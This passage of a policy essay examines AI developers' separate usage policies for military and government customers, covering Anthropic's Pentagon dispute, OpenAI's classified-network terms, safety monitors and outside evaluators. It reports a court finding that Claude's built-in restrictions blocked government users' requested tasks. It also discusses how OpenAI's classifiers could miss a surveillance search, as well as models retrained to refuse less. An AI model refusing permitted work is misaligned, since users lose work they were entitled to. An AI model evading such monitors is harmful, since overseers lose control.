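Much of the judgment is about distinguishing a parent that oversees its subsidiary from one that operates the subsidiary's plant. Directors often sit on both companies' boards, and courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they run its business. A parent may also monitor results, approve budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator. But one man who had played a conspicuous part in the plant's environmental affairs worked only for the parent, so he couldn't have been acting as an officer of the subsidiary. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at his role.

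On this reasoning, Tarn would not be liable merely because it owned Tarn Federal and issued a usage policy for the whole group. It would be much more exposed to liability if its own engineers, who held no post at Tarn Federal, had chosen the training examples that removed the refusals, or if it had hosted the variant and decided which filters to switch off. Parent companies in AI groups probably tend to be involved in these ways, since few people know how to retrain a frontier model and most of them will work for the company that built it.

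*Bestfoods* interpreted an environmental statute, so someone harmed by an AI model would need a different legal basis, such as negligence. The principle that a company answers for its own conduct is general, though. It has an awkward side. A parent whose safety staff closely supervise a subsidiary's model may take on more legal risk than one that hands over the weights and asks no questions. (Handing over dangerous weights without asking questions could be negligent too, which limits the advantage.)

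### Safety claims that are untrue of a subsidiary

Tarn states on its website that its models will not help anyone build a bomb. This is true of the model it sells to the public but not of Tarn Federal's. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, said in a 1983 policy statement that a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The commission presumes that express claims are material and doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

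Some people choose a company partly for what it declines to do elsewhere. This weakens Tarn's best defence, which is that its subscribers got the model they paid for, one that refuses, and its government customers knew they were buying the other one. California's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had publicly defended the working conditions in factories that made its shoes, most of which belonged to independent contractors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued on behalf of the general public, alleging that the statements were false. The court held that they were commercial speech, so California's laws against false advertising could apply. Nike settled before any court decided whether the statements were untrue. If a company can be held responsible for what it tells shoppers about a contractor's factory, a claim about its own subsidiary's model seems no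 safer.

How far a safety commitment binds a company depends a lot on its wording. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. OpenAI's promise to uphold its red lines "across all deployments of our models" is specific enough that a single deployment that crossed one would contradict it. Anthropic's constitution openly allows for exceptions, so a complaint based on it would start at a disadvantage.

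SB 53 has its own ban on false statements, which applies even if nobody bought anything. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one must not misstate its compliance with its own framework. Anthropic had argued for a rule that would make it explicitly illegal for a lab to lie about its compliance. The ban covers only frontier developers and excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California could act if Tarn's chief executive falsely claimed that every Tarn variant blocks help with biological weapons. If a Tarn Federal salesman made the same claim about the variant, SB 53 probably wouldn't apply to him or his employer, and an aggrieved buyer would have to rely on general law.

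### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The clearest language about subsidiaries comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in exchange for commitments from OpenAI.

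The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries". It also confirms that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety practices of the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates with respect to model development and deployment". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the scope of the committee's oversight in almost the same words. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

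OpenAI Public Sector, LLC falls within this oversight as long as the nonprofit controls it through the companies in between. If the LLC retrained a model to refuse less, as Tarn Federal did, that would be model development on any reading, and selling the result would be deployment, so the committee could examine the variant and block it. None of the voluntary pledges or statutes discussed above gives anyone as clear a power over a subsidiary's model.

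The committee's power over a subsidiary's contracts is less certain. Under the Californian agreement, a separate contract gives the committee an effective right to approve "PBC actions relating to safety and security" (PBC stands for public benefit corporation). If the public-sector company signs a deal with the Pentagon, it is unclear whether this counts as an action of the corporation. It is also unclear whether permission to use a model for planning a raid, for example, is a safety matter or an ordinary business term. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has neither published the contract nor explained how it interprets "safety and security". The coalition has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon agreement.

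The committee has used its authority on other occasions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused further delays by requesting more information. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The coalition's opposition influences how it reads the evidence, but OpenAI could easily answer this point by naming any staff the committee has.

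If OpenAI broke the agreement, the California attorney general could take the nonprofit to court in San Francisco. Members of the public and soldiers using the model are not parties to the agreement.

The agreements also limit the reasons for which OpenAI may accept a contract. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, scholars of corporate law and business, argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that the new structure still makes defence work easier to justify, because OpenAI can present the income as funding for its nonprofit's charitable projects. They think Anthropic is less able to do this because its structure ties the company itself to safe AI development. The directors' duty should rule out the charitable argument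 wherever a contract raises a safety or security issue, but which contracts do so depends on a definition that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Anthropic's structure did not stop the company from writing exceptions for intelligence agencies in 2024 or accepting a Pentagon award in 2025.

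## Is a second usage policy a breach or legitimate tailoring?

A company can break its word without breaking any law. Suppose a developer tells the public that its model will not serve a certain use, and a company it owns then sells the model for exactly that use. Critics would call this a breach. The developer would probably reply that it had tailored its rules to a different kind of customer. The critics' argument has three premises:

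1. The developer promised that its model would not serve the use.
2. The developer controls the company that sells the model.
3. That company permits the use.

They conclude that the developer has either broken its promise or made it empty. A promise is empty if the developer keeps to its wording but exempts the only customers who were ever likely to do what it forbids. For example, a ban on using a model to steer missiles would be empty if it exempted armed forces, because hardly anybody else has missiles.

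### Where the argument can fail

Often the developer has made no promise about the use that the second policy allows. Many safety commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, concern catastrophic risk. A subsidiary that let a police force identify everyone at a protest would not breach that framework. A developer may also publish exceptions to its policy, as Anthropic did for selected agencies in 2024. A company that forbids weapons work except for certain customers does not breach its policy by serving them.

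Some promises, however, name specific uses, as OpenAI's red lines do with mass surveillance. A company can also create an expectation without a formal promise, by advertising its caution and letting people assume that it applies everywhere. That is enough for a complaint that the company misled the public, but not that it broke a promise. And some exceptions, such as "unless we agree otherwise", are so broad that they leave almost no promise to keep.

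The premise about control is also open to doubt, because a developer may be unable to enforce even its own terms. Anthropic cannot see directly how the Pentagon uses its models and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

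A developer that signed away the power to stop a use it had promised to prevent can't later plead powerlessness, because it was in control when it supplied the weights and approved the terms. Compulsion is a better excuse. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions. If it had carried out the threat, nobody could fairly have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise.

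The remaining objection is that a request may be safe when it comes from a vetted user, so a seller can allow it without allowing the harmful use it might serve for someone else. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A promise not to help people spread disease gives a seller reason to refuse a stranger's question about a dangerous germ, but probably not to refuse the same question from the CDC.

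Vetting customers can justify looser rules on biology or computer security, where the danger depends on who is asking, much more easily than on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, where the use itself is dangerous. Mass surveillance mostly requires the powers of a state, so a developer that has checked that its customer is a government agency has confirmed that the customer could carry it out. The same is true of autonomous weapons.

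### Four ways to sell the same exception

Changing one feature of these arrangements at a time helps show which feature matters morally. Tarn, the invented AI company that owns Tarn Federal, states on its website that nobody may use its model to choose targets for air strikes. An allied air force wants to use the model for that purpose. Tarn could allow this in four ways, each differing from the previous one in a single respect.

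| Arrangement | Who signs with the air force | Are the looser rules public? | Does Tarn control the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for vetted customers | Tarn | Yes | Tarn is the seller |
| Subsidiary with published rules | Tarn Federal | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidiary with unpublished rules | Tarn Federal | No | Yes |
| Licensee with unpublished rules | An independent company | No | No |

If Tarn rewrites its website to exempt vetted air forces and then signs the contract, it has changed its rule openly. People who subscribed because of the old rule have a grievance, but they can see the change and leave. Later subscribers have no such grievance. Many people will object to Tarn helping to choose targets at all, and that objection would be just as strong if Tarn had never promised anything.

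Moving the contract to Tarn Federal and publishing its rules changes very little. The same executives decide, the air force gets the same answers and the public can read the same terms. The move may affect who is liable and which statutes apply, but it's hard to see why it should make Tarn more or less honest. One practical risk is that most readers will never find the exception if Tarn leaves the word "nobody" on its own website and publishes the exception only on Tarn Federal's. Tarn can avoid this by adding a sentence to its own website that mentions the exception and links to it.

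When Tarn Federal keeps its rules secret, Tarn is knowingly leaving a false statement on its website. Subscribers, investors and staff continue to rely on that statement. An engineer who joined Tarn because of its rule on air strikes may spend a year improving the model that picks the targets. People outside can't object to the arrangement because they don't know about it.

Tarn might defend the secrecy by saying that armed forces can't publish their methods. That is a good reason to hide which air force is buying and what the model does for it, but a poor reason to hide that an exception exists. Tarn could write that nobody may choose targets with its model "except some government customers under separate terms", and an enemy would learn nothing useful.

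With an independent licensee, whether the second policy is a breach depends more on what Tarn promised. Tarn would have kept its word if it had promised only not to sell its model for targeting. But it said that nobody may use the model this way, and it could hold a licensee to that only by writing the ban into the licence. If Tarn left the ban out while knowing that the licensee supplied armed forces, it is nearly as much to blame as it would be for a subsidiary's sale. If it included the ban and the licensee ignored it, the licensee is at fault, provided Tarn acts once it finds out. OpenAI's position in 2023, when Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to defence customers while OpenAI banned military use, falls somewhere between these two cases. Exactly where depends on licence terms that are not public.

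So Tarn has deceived people if it kept the rules secret, and it must answer for the seller's conduct to the extent that it controls the seller. The separate entity matters only if it helps to hide the rules or actually reduces Tarn's control, for instance because the subsidiary has a board that can overrule the parent. Publishing the rules avoids deception, but it doesn't make it acceptable to sell the model for something wicked.

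### Anthropic's second policy and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's work for the Pentagon resembles Tarn's exception for vetted customers. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to Lin's order, the usage policy for those platforms had fewer restrictions than the commercial one by January 2026. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

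The public knew about part of this. When Anthropic described its exceptions in 2024, it listed malicious cyber operations among the uses it still prohibited. Anthropic could argue that a lawful military attack isn't malicious, but few readers of that announcement would have guessed that a later version of the policy would allow offensive operations. Judged by the Tarn cases, Anthropic was open about having a second policy, but the announcement gave little indication of how far that policy would eventually go.

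The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment on the department's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

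Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

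On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general rule in an AI strategy memo, which ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". From then on, a developer that wanted its own limits was asking for an exception to the Pentagon's policy, even as the Pentagon was asking for an exception to the developer's.

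Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

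The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from procurement for national security systems, and it covered the products of Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates as well as its own. The exclusion would therefore still have applied to the whole group if Anthropic had kept its government work in a separate company.

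The Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving military operations. Michael based this on a December 2025 meeting at which, he stated, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. This is probably the most damaging fact for Anthropic, because no commander wants to wait for a supplier to answer a call. But the offer made the policy more flexible, since without it Anthropic would have refused any request for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

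Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with a contractor, the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's record doesn't show whether the executive's doubts were technical, legal or moral, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government in public, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no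 riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its case rested on whether it could trust Anthropic.

Lin found it striking that the Pentagon had shown so little fear of sabotage. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the usage restrictions were in force. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

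A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute, a 2018 supply-chain security law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Unlike Lin, the majority believed the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because Anthropic favoured regulating AI.

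The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. In her view, its history concerned hostile states, not contractors that openly enforce their own terms. The latter seems to describe Anthropic better, since it gave the customer its restrictions in writing, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. The majority has a point about refusals, though, since a refusal in the middle of an operation can do harm whatever the model's maker intended.

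The litigation isn't over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against an earlier injunction from Lin, but both parties had asked to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling too.

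The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. Its chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin.

Neither court decided whether a developer *should* limit lawful military uses. Lin treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers as undisputed. The appeals court held that the Pentagon may treat a supplier's limits as part of a security risk, so a developer that wants a second policy with a few firm bans now risks losing its military customers and the contractors who serve them.

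### Who should decide about lawful military uses

Hegseth argues that elected government should decide. When he announced the label, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the armed forces' fate belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives". The appeals court's majority reasoned similarly and left the President and the Secretary of War to balance the competing risks. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, makes a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a critical supplier taking the business and reserving control over lawful military uses.

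There are good reasons for this view. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. A general who plans around a tool needs to know it will be available, and at a critical moment the company's idea of autonomous warfare may differ from the general's.

However, a supplier's conditions amount to a "veto" only if the military can't decline them and buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and publicly agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, not private companies. The objection would be much stronger if one developer were far ahead of the others, or if all of them adopted the same ban.

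In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker argues that limiting a model to "lawful" uses leaves governments a great deal of room, because they interpret the law that binds them. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, cites the Bush administration's memos on torture and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its count of drone-strike casualties. Congress and the courts exist to correct such practices, as defenders of the clause can point out, but a classified programme may run for years before either looks at it, and a developer has to decide whether the limit is sufficient before it signs.

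Anthropic argues that a developer may refuse to sell for some uses. Its case is strongest on autonomous weapons, because there it rests on the company's knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. Manufacturers of products such as ladders routinely declare them unfit for certain jobs, and few people think this usurps anyone's authority.

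The surveillance limit needs a different defence. Part of Amodei's argument was technical, but his claim that the law has fallen behind AI is a political judgement, which a company has no special standing to make. The refusal is still defensible, because leaving everything to the government is least reassuring in cases like surveillance of citizens, where the government would be judging its own conduct. A company's refusal also leaves Congress free to authorise the programme and other suppliers free to run it.

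A refusal based on reliability also lasts only until the technology is reliable enough. Shoker points out that Amodei's statement of February 26 left open support for fully autonomous weapons once that happens. Existing US policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over such weapons, so in Shoker's reading, Anthropic might end up accepting something looser than current government policy. People who take "no autonomous weapons" as a principle have misunderstood the promise, although Anthropic did state the condition publicly.

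Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, takes a third position: companies should not settle questions of war at all. Taken strictly, this counts against both sides of the dispute, because a developer that writes careful bans and one that accepts every lawful use have each made a decision that belongs to somebody else. But legislatures may not have acted. Even in Europe, as Constantin notes, a developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, since the AI Act exempts purely military systems. Until a legislature sets the rules, a developer offered a contract must sign or refuse, and either choice affects how armies use AI. Khlaaf's position is therefore better as a reason to demand legislation than as advice to a company deciding whether to sign.

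In Shoker's account, the leading developers have no coherent policies on military use, and they keep their rules vague and changeable to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. Her example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's openly available models. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in February 2026 that this use would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. One part of the system turned spoken commands into digital instructions. The policy forbade this if it counts as helping to build a weapon, but allowed it if the model can be judged separately from the weapon.

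This kind of vagueness makes a second usage policy almost unnecessary. A developer with a vague ban can serve a customer under its existing policy, whereas a precise ban would force it to publish an exception, hide one or turn the customer away. Critics can't show that the developer broke a promise, because the vague wording leaves it unclear what was promised.

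## Who can check how the second deployment is used

Even a precise ban does little unless somebody can find out when a customer breaks it. The developer's safety staff, the customer, outside evaluators or the public might do this for a second deployment. OpenAI's agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks is a useful test case because OpenAI has published some of the terms and says it can check compliance itself.

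### OpenAI's terms for classified networks

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached the agreement on February 27, 2026, and OpenAI published extracts the next day. On March 2 it published two more clauses, after critics objected that the first version did not rule out domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said that "our signed agreement" reflects the company's red lines. That doesn't show whether the signed agreement includes the March wording, because OpenAI announced the red lines before that wording.

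The table sorts the terms by what would stop the Pentagon from crossing each limit.

| Term | What OpenAI has published | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Surveillance (February) | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Mostly existing law |
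| Surveillance (March) | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Contract |
| Hosting | Cloud only | Technology |
| Safety stack | OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards | Technology, if the contract protects OpenAI's right to run it |
| Cleared staff | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers take part | Contract |
| Termination | OpenAI may end the contract after a violation | Contract |

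The first term allows any lawful use, so its limits depend largely on who decides what is lawful. Altman told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to a CNBC report cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the weapons clause forbids this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these required human control over a weapon, the clause would not stop a model from directing it. The same condition applies to OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions. The clause also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems, but that directive sets rules for fielding such weapons and does not ban them.

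OpenAI says the Pentagon can't loosen these limits by changing its policies, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and weapons as they exist today. The published extracts only partly support this. They include a date for the weapons directive, but not for "applicable law" or the phrase about law, regulation and policy. A court could easily read those undated terms as meaning whatever rules are in force at the time. Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

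The firmest limit on weapons is therefore technical. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which cloud hosting rules out. That is a good argument about a drone that has to keep searching for targets after an enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working connection could receive its target from a model in a data centre. Cloud hosting makes OpenAI's models much less suitable for autonomous weapons, but OpenAI overstates this limit by concluding that such a use "cannot happen".

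### A search through purchased phone records

The February wording on surveillance mostly repeats existing law, which lets American authorities buy personal data from brokers. It therefore does not prevent them from buying such data and analysing it with AI. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune (2026) that analysing enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. In 2021 Senator Ron Wyden's office found that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had paid for access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant.

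The March clauses are the only published limit that seems to forbid something the law allows, because they cover "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". But they apply only to "deliberate" tracking and to systems "intentionally" used for surveillance.

Suppose a security officer at a naval base in Virginia suspects that a foreign agent is watching the gates. The officer buys a month of phone-location records for the surrounding streets and asks the model which phones keep stopping nearby. The records include thousands of local residents. The purchase is lawful, and the search has a defined purpose, so it is probably not the "unconstrained" monitoring that the February clause forbids. Under the March clauses, a government lawyer could argue that the officer was intentionally tracking one foreigner and came across the Americans incidentally. Agencies have made the same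 argument to defend other collection of Americans' data. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was "the get out of jail free card".

OpenAI's classifiers would then have to detect what the contract missed. Their input would be rows of coordinates and a request to find a pattern, much as it would be if the officer were tracking fishing boats. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would need to know whose phones the coordinates came from and why the officer wanted the data, so a person with a security clearance would probably have to investigate.

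### Filters and staff inside the network

OpenAI states that it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and that running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Fortune reported that OpenAI still had to build some of these systems at the time of signing. OpenAI describes the stack only in its own commentary, not in the contract language it published. The redacted "System Oversight" section may contain a clause that protects the stack. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain who reads the exchanges that the classifiers flag, or what that person can do about them.

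The evidence about OpenAI's staff is better. A contract amendment of February 27, obtained by The Intercept, provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, to help government employees set up and use the system. OpenAI says cleared safety researchers will also be "in the loop". Some of these people may notice misuse, but the engineers are not there to inspect how the system is used, and the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees.

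OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract if the Pentagon violates it. OpenAI would first have to discover the violation, and might then need the government's approval to terminate under the presidential memo of June 2026. The memo could also limit the safety stack, because it covers degrading a model as well as disabling it, and a classifier update that blocks more requests arguably degrades the model.

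### What Anthropic can see of Claude

Anthropic claims far less access to Claude in classified systems than OpenAI does to its own models. In an April 2026 filing reported by Newsday, it told the federal appeals court in Washington that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company denied having any visibility into the deployed model or any "kill switch" for it.

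According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it remotely as it would ordinary software. Any change means training a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Claude Gov, the variant for national security customers, runs with a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

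Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. His account helped the company, which was defending itself against the charge that it might sabotage Claude. But the Pentagon, which controls the systems and had strong reason to contradict him, offered no evidence against his account. The Pentagon even relied on his description of its own testing and backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door.

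These facts partly support OpenAI's complaint that other developers had cut their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov still has some safeguards from its training, but the limits on surveillance and weapons exist only in the contract, and the customer holds the only record of its own risky prompts.

OpenAI's approach carries a risk for the customer, however, because a developer that can block forbidden uses can also interrupt permitted ones, by mistake or on purpose. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, justified the label on Anthropic partly by warning that the company could "disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. OpenAI advertises a similar power, to run and update filters on a live system, as a safeguard. Anthropic answered Michael by showing that it could do neither of the things he described, which also meant that it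 could not detect a breach of its own terms.

The Pentagon seems to have accepted from OpenAI what it feared from Anthropic, presumably because OpenAI's powers are weaker than they sound or because the Pentagon trusts OpenAI more. Dario Amodei favoured the first explanation and called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was hardly neutral, having written the memo within hours of losing the same customer, but the published extracts don't refute his explanation.

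### What the customer can check

The Pentagon sees much more than its suppliers do, including the prompts and the answers. It also works with cloud providers to evaluate every new Claude model before approving it for operational use. The testers write prompts that resemble real work and compare the model's behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

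These tests are a sensible way to find out whether a model can do a job. They are less reliable for finding what the government said it feared, which Lawfare describes as "undisclosed guardrails" that enact the company's private moral views. With any developer's model, a tester discovers a refusal only by asking a question that triggers it, and nobody can try every question that might come up in a war.

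The Pentagon's own lawyers and commanders could enforce a supplier's limits from inside, but they work for the customer whose compliance needs checking. The former official who criticised the word "intentional" doubted that this would work, and asked whether a one-star general could report misuse without the Defense Secretary reassigning them. Congress could also ask questions, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that there has been too little transparency about military AI for legislators to oversee it properly.

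### The document about "minimal refusal rates"

The public depends on what the other parties release. OpenAI has not published the full agreement, and its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, told one questioner that she didn't agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Even the assurance that intelligence agencies such as the NSA won't use the models appears only in OpenAI's commentary, not in the March clauses it quoted. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the contract contains it. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

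Government records can help, but the disputed document about "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" that became public in September 2026 left many questions open. The Intercept had sued the Pentagon for its AI contracts and asked only for final, executed documents. The document it received was a version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement labelled P00003, and nothing on it marked it as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

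The government's lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that this was the executed contract, but withdrew the confirmation after the outlet also contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested the document might be a draft, promised a full account of the mix-up and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer promised the correct version, without giving a definite date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the wording and that the company had "never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The government does not appear to have released the corrected document.

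It is therefore clear that the Pentagon made the request, but not how OpenAI answered. The February 6 signature shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but that may not be the version The Intercept received. OpenAI's denial covers every contract it has ever signed with the Pentagon, while the Pentagon's denial would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase.

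The February 27 agreement still has a heading about special models above its redacted text, so the plan for them seems to have survived, whatever happened to their definition. The released papers do not show that OpenAI delivered such a model, or which requests it would refuse.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. The phrase could also describe a model that answers soldiers' legitimate questions and still refuses the rest. OpenAI said in February that it was not providing "guardrails off" models, which would rule out a model without any safeguards but not one with fewer refusals. The corrected contract would show what the Pentagon ordered, but somebody would have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

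### What outside evaluators may look at

Outside evaluators could run such tests because they can sign confidentiality agreements and obtain security clearances. Until recently they often received only the finished model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all deployments.

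The terms of such tests can be restrictive. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. But OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual guardrails. If OpenAI can give outsiders access to that version, it could probably give them access to a government variant too, unless the variant itself is classified. They would not need to see any military prompts to test it.

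According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leading developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators much broader access, letting them see training, evaluation and deployment roughly as an employee would. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

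Two of OpenAI's four agreements seem to leave out government customers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying OpenAI's training, evaluations and *internal* deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The whole programme is meant to cover "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems", according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The safety stack on classified networks would fit that description, but it is unclear whether METR or Goodfire may examine it.

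METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a similar focus. It assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies might act against their developers' wishes. The assessment period included the day OpenAI made its classified agreement, but the report did not examine what customers did with the models.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot does not meet that commitment.

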